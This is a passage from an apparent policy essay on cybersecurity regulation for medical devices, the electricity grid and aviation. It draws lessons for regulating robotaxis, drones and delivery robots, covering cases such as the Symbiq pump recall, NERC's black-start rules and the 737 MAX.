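These figures measure disclosure. Most of what a maker tells the FDA is confidential, so the public summary may omit a pump's strong encryption, or mention "cybersecurity" in passing for a pump with a shared password. Many older devices also had no wireless link to attack. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 1,845 recalls and found that only 31 involved products capable of wireless communication.

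The increase after 2014 may reflect the FDA's first guidance, but makers were also connecting more devices in those years. The study does show that a hospital comparing two products by their public summaries would have learned almost nothing about their security.

### The Symbiq pump

In 2013 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, invited about a dozen hackers to spend a week attacking its equipment. The hackers broke into nearly everything, according to MedCity News' *Are connected medical devices a disaster waiting to happen?* (2015). One of them, Billy Rios, then bought a used Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient at a set rate. He chose that model because it was on eBay for about $100. He reported serious flaws to the government and complained that the FDA seemed to be waiting for someone to be killed.

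On 31 July 2015 the FDA warned that an intruder on a hospital's network could change the dose a Symbiq infusion pump delivered. The agency knew of no such attack on a hospital, but strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible (American Hospital Association, 2015). It was the first time the FDA had advised against using a device because of a cybersecurity risk.

Leverett and colleagues describe the FDA's action on Hospira's Symbiq pump as an order, but it was only a warning, and it probably cost Hospira very little. According to *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* (Thibault, 2015), the company had announced in May 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq, and planned to have it off the market by December 2015. The case shows that the FDA would issue a warning before a patient was hurt, but not that it would act against a pump the maker still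 wanted to sell. Leverett and colleagues add that researchers had found similar problems in at least 300 other devices, and that the FDA was unwilling to investigate how many more were vulnerable.

Two later cases are more informative because patients were relying on the devices. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reports that in August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for pacemakers in about 465,000 patients. In June 2019 the FDA warned about flaws in Medtronic insulin pumps that no update could fix, so the company had to recall 11 models. If a maker does not build in a way to update its product, it may later have to replace the product.

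The pacemaker flaws became public when an investment firm, Muddy Waters, announced them after betting that the maker's share price would fall. Such bets can fund security research that the maker doesn't want done, but they also reward people for frightening patients.

A hospital can't unplug every insecure device, because patients need the treatment. Security measures can also get in the way of care. For example, a nurse wearing gloves can't use a fingerprint reader to open a medicine cabinet. *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* (Freyer, 2024) reviewed 34 laws, standards and guides from seven jurisdictions and international bodies. Most acknowledged cybersecurity risks, but only eight gave examples or methods for weighing them against a device's benefits. Robot makers will need such methods too, because taking a delivery robot out of service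 may delay a patient's medicine.

### One hospital's purchasing requirements

The Mayo Clinic began writing security requirements into its tenders and contracts. By 2018 it required vendors to answer detailed questionnaires showing that a device met minimum standards, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Experts gather in Twin Cities to discuss protecting medical targets from hackers* (2018). Debra Bruemmer, a senior security manager at Mayo, said of the devices it checked, "we haven't found one yet that doesn't need any attention". Mayo's staff also worked with makers to remove leftover development tools and close unused ports.

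Slides from the Mayo Clinic list using its influence to benefit society as one aim of this work. That aim is realistic because a manufacturer that closes a port for Mayo will probably ship the same device to other hospitals.

Few hospitals could do the same testing. Mayo Clinic's testing manual, *Vulnerability Assessments*, allows an average of three weeks and two specialists per product, and warns that people with the necessary skills are relatively rare. In 2018 Mayo had nearly 32,000 connected devices from 321 vendors. Testing just one product from each vendor would take about 1,900 weeks of specialist work, or roughly 40 years for one person.

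Even Mayo had limited influence over vendors after a sale. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which encrypted files for ransom, caused British hospitals to cancel nearly 19,500 appointments and operations. A year later, some vendors still hadn't told Mayo how they would protect their devices against the worm.

The HSCC, a council of American healthcare organisations, publishes model security clauses for contracts between hospitals and device makers (HSCC, 2025). Smaller hospitals can at least copy these clauses into their own contracts.

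### Results since 2023

Little public data exists on what section 524B has achieved. The FDA does not appear to have published how many applications it has refused for missing security information. The FDA's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* counts 68 cybersecurity-related recalls in the first ten years of the agency's security team, but gives no yearly figures for comparing recalls before and after the law.

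The consultancy Blue Goat Cyber reports in its *Press kit* that, of more than 30 FDA letters it reviewed requesting further information, 90% raised gaps in the software bill of materials. Usually the list existed but left out details such as when support for a component would end. The figure is weak evidence about applications in general, because the letters all concern applications the FDA had questioned and the company sells help with answering them. It does suggest that reviewers now read these lists.

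Safety alerts are easier to count. Menon lists 18 cybersecurity communications up to January 2025:

| Years | FDA cybersecurity communications |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 2 |
| 2017–2019 | 7 |
| 2020–2022 | 8 |
| 2023–January 2025 | 1 |

Menon concludes that alerts increased over time, but they did so only until 2022. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, which includes news from June 2026, lists no further alerts. The law is unlikely to explain much of the drop, since most devices in hospitals were designed before it applied. The FDA chooses which flaws deserve an alert, and it may have become more selective.

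The FDA knew of no injury or death in any case on its list. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that attackers have not commonly exploited flaws in medical devices, although the devices still put hospital networks at risk. Both findings can include only attacks that someone recognised. Leverett and colleagues point out that plane crashes are highly public, whereas medical devices fail one at a time, and mostly in patients who are already very sick. If an intruder changed the dose on one patient's pump, a doctor might well blame the illness for the harm.

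The FDA now has the legal power it lacked in 2014, but it still has poor incident data. Leverett and colleagues suggested copying the system for medicines, in which doctors and companies report suspected side effects and regulators look for patterns. A pump would also need to keep a log that investigators could trust, or they couldn't work out what had happened when someone reported a suspicious overdose.

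### Electricity: how a security rule weakened the grid

After a blackout, engineers need some power stations that can start without electricity from the grid. This ability is called black start, and a fossil-fuel station generally has it only if it has auxiliary diesel generators.

NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, required security controls for "critical assets", which included any power station with black start, the ability to start up without power from the grid. According to Leverett and colleagues, operators could not pass the expense on to customers as a regulated cost. Some plant managers therefore removed the diesel generators used for black start so that their stations no longer fell under the rule. This made the grid harder to restart after an attack or an ordinary failure.

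Leverett and colleagues take this story from an earlier work and don't say how many plants were involved, but NERC's own documents support it. According to notes attached to a later version of its standard, one regional coordinator reported losing 25% of its black-start resources because of the first version. The notes also attribute the wider decline to environmental rules and other risks, so security costs were not the only cause.

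The managers' decision is easy to understand. Suppose a station earns $150,000 a year for providing black start and spends $50,000 maintaining the diesel generators. If the security rule costs another $200,000 a year, the station loses $100,000 a year by continuing to provide it. Even a manager who cares about security might struggle to defend that loss to the owners.

The first version of the standard also left companies to decide which of their assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's security chief complained that only 29% of the responding companies that owned or ran power stations had identified even one. Some of the others probably had only small plants that didn't matter much, but companies also had a reason not to look very hard, since identifying critical assets would add to their compliance costs.

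### Later reforms to the grid rules

The version of NERC's cybersecurity standards for the North American grid that took effect in 2016 replaced companies' own judgement with fixed criteria and sorted systems into high, medium and low impact. Black-start stations can start up without power from the grid. NERC put them in the low category, which has much lighter requirements, because it feared losing more of them. This kept the stations available but left weaker protection on equipment the country would badly need after an attack.

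Paying for the security is a better solution. PJM, which runs the largest American electricity market, lets black-start stations recover the costs of complying with NERC's standards. In the example above, customers would pay an extra $200,000 and get both the black start and the protection. In 2023 federal regulators also introduced financial incentives for utilities' security spending, but only for spending beyond what the rules require.

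The 2016 version also led some operators to avoid its stricter requirements in a way that helped security. A large power station's control system falls into the medium category, and so faces those requirements, if an attack on it could remove 1,500 megawatts from the grid within 15 minutes. These operators separated the controls of their generating units so that no single system could cause such a loss. As a result, an intruder who broke into one control system could do less damage.

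Whether avoiding a rule does harm therefore depends on what brings a machine within its scope. Companies may remove a useful feature if the rule applies to machines that have it, but if the rule applies to machines that could do a certain amount of damage, they may make the machine less dangerous instead. For example, the American registration requirement for recreational drones starts at 250 grams, and DJI sells several models that weigh 249. Those drones avoid registration, but they also do less harm than heavier ones when they hit someone.

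A security rule for robots could similarly apply its strictest requirements to any server that can command more than 1,000 machines. A maker might split its fleet among several servers with separate keys, which would limit what one intruder could do. Officials would have to check that the servers were really separate, because an intruder who obtained an administrator password shared by all of them could command the whole fleet.

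A rule that covered only robots with remote updates would repeat the black-start mistake. A maker could escape it by removing the update channel, leaving customers with robots that nobody could easily fix. The FDA's broad definition avoids most of this problem because a device with a USB port is still covered even if the maker removes its wireless link.

The British government decided to introduce smart electricity meters in 2009. In 2010 Ross Anderson and a colleague asked whether it made sense to fit every home with a remotely controlled off switch without first making sure that an enemy couldn't use it. Officials redesigned the security before most of the meters were installed. A robot maker can likewise change its design cheaply with 500 machines in service, but would find it much harder with 500,000.

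### How aviation handles hacking

Airworthiness security means protecting an aircraft from deliberate electronic interference that could make it unsafe to fly. It became urgent when aircraft makers began to connect systems they had kept apart. In 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set special security conditions for the Boeing 787, because the aircraft's design could have let passengers reach networks it needed for flight.

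Industry committees later wrote a common process, published as DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. The manufacturer first agrees on a security plan with the authority. Its engineers define the boundary of each system, then ask what an intruder could do to the aircraft. They rate the result on the scale that safety engineers use for ordinary failures, from "no effect" to "catastrophic". More serious results require stronger evidence of protection. Under a companion standard, testers also try to prove that the protection fails, which is called "refutation".

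The shared scale is a good idea because it gives safety and security engineers a common measure, which the medical-device experts interviewed by Thompson and colleagues lacked. A company that builds delivery robots could, for example, give "rolls into traffic" the same severity rating whether the cause is a broken motor or a forged command.

Europe's certification rules for large aeroplanes have included a security requirement since 2021, and the regulator accepts this process as a way to meet it. In August 2024, the FAA proposed a general rule to replace the special conditions it sets for individual designs.

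The process covers forged data but excludes jamming, which often causes airliners near conflict zones to lose satellite positioning. An airliner has other ways to navigate and two pilots who can use them, while a small delivery drone may have only a cheap camera to fall back on. A drone standard with the same exclusion would leave out one of the most common attacks.

New European rules, called Part-IS, extend security duties from the aircraft to the organisations around it. They have applied to most aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance firms and air traffic control since February 2026. Each organisation must run an information security management system and report serious incidents to its authority, with a full report within 72 hours. An organisation can get an exemption if it shows that its work poses no security risk to aviation safety.

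If an incident affects an aircraft or one of its components, the organisation must also tell the company responsible for the design. Medam found this kind of duty missing between charger makers and car makers. Part-IS has been in force too briefly to know whether it prevents attacks.

### Confidential reporting

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

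Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. It runs the system because it has no power to punish anyone. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

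NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. They are good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common those hazards are, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people trust NASA more.

A similar system could suit robotaxis. A remote operator who clicked on a fraudulent link, or an engineer who left a debug port open, may keep quiet for fear of being fired. A regulator's promise not to punish them wouldn't be enough, because their employer could still fire them. European aviation law limits employers' power to punish staff for honest mistakes they report, except in cases such as gross negligence.

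Security reports are harder to anonymise than aviation safety reports. A report that a hospital delivery robot accepts commands from any logged-in customer might immediately identify the maker and tell attackers what to try. NASA can publish a warning about a confusing runway sign the same week, but the people running a similar scheme for robots would often have to wait for a fix. They would also have to keep a private database that many intelligence agencies would want to steal.

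### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. No attacker was involved, but the case shows how a regulator can miss a dangerous design when the manufacturer does much of the checking.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the software kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

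Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. In its safety assessment, Boeing rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees. A congressional investigation found that about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work and that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the investigators obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

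The FAA decides what to examine closely based partly on the manufacturer's own ratings, a weakness that UN Regulation No. 155 shares. Once Boeing had underestimated the danger of MCAS, the FAA had less reason to look at it. Defenders of delegation can fairly say that American airlines had very few fatal accidents under the FAA's system in the decade before 2018. The FAA also could not hire enough engineers to check every part itself, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best.

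Money also affected what Boeing disclosed. Airlines pay for the extra training pilots need before they fly an aircraft with different controls, which is why Boeing gave its 757 and 767 the same cockpit. Leverett and colleagues see this incentive as an advantage over hospitals, where nurses may have to use infusion pumps from six makers with conflicting keypads. But the cost of training also gave Boeing a reason to play down differences between aircraft. The company had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if regulators required simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

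A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. Neither measure adds many engineers to the FAA's own staff. A robotaxi authority that relied on the maker's experts could reduce the danger by choosing a few low-rated risks at random and having its own staff reassess them from scratch.

### Whether the same conditions hold for autonomous systems

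Five conditions affected how well the rules worked in these sectors. They hold to very different degrees for autonomous systems:

| Condition | Driverless vehicles | Small drones | Delivery and household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator has experts | Sometimes | In aviation safety more than security | Rarely |
| Someone records and investigates incidents | Crashes yes, attacks less reliably | Mostly serious accidents | Hardly ever |
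| Whoever pays for security also bears the harm | Largely, if the operator owns the fleet | Varies with the buyer | Rarely |
| Authorities can find and stop the whole fleet | Usually | Partly, through registration | Only with the maker's help |
| The maker can deliver updates quickly | Yes, unless approval delays them | Usually | Usually, until support ends |

Among autonomous systems, robotaxis are the most like airliners. A few companies run large fleets, crashes attract attention, and authorities know which company to contact. Confidential reporting and independent investigation should therefore transfer fairly well. Aviation's practices would be harder to apply to privately owned self-driving cars, because second and third owners may ignore recalls and the maker may stop providing updates.

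Household robots resemble hospital equipment in that buyers can't judge their security, old models stay in use, and few people investigate when one fails. The FDA's experience suggests that voluntary guidance can prepare an industry for binding rules, but the change took nine years, which is a long time when makers may redesign their robots every year. Europe is moving faster with the Cyber Resilience Act. As happened with electricity, makers could respond to the Act's duties by cutting useful connections, although competition for customers should discourage that more than it did at power stations.

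Aviation authorities understand collisions and airspace, and NASA has accepted safety reports from drone operators since 2021. But a hobbyist whose drone vanishes will often blame the battery, even if someone jammed the drone's signal. A cheap log of lost signals and rejected commands would help identify the cause, provided it survives the crash.

The most important difference is how failures spread. The aviation industry can learn from accidents because aircraft usually fail one at a time. After the first MAX crash, regulators had more than four months to ground the fleet and failed to do so. When they did ground it, only 387 aircraft were affected. An attacker with access to a robot maker's update server might reach every machine in an afternoon, so the first incident could also be the worst.

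Makers can recreate some of aviation's advantage by sending each update to 1% of the fleet first and waiting a few days before sending it to the rest. This catches mistakes and careless attackers, but not malicious code set to activate after the wait. Using separate signing keys for different groups of robots would help more, as long as makers don't store them all in the same place.
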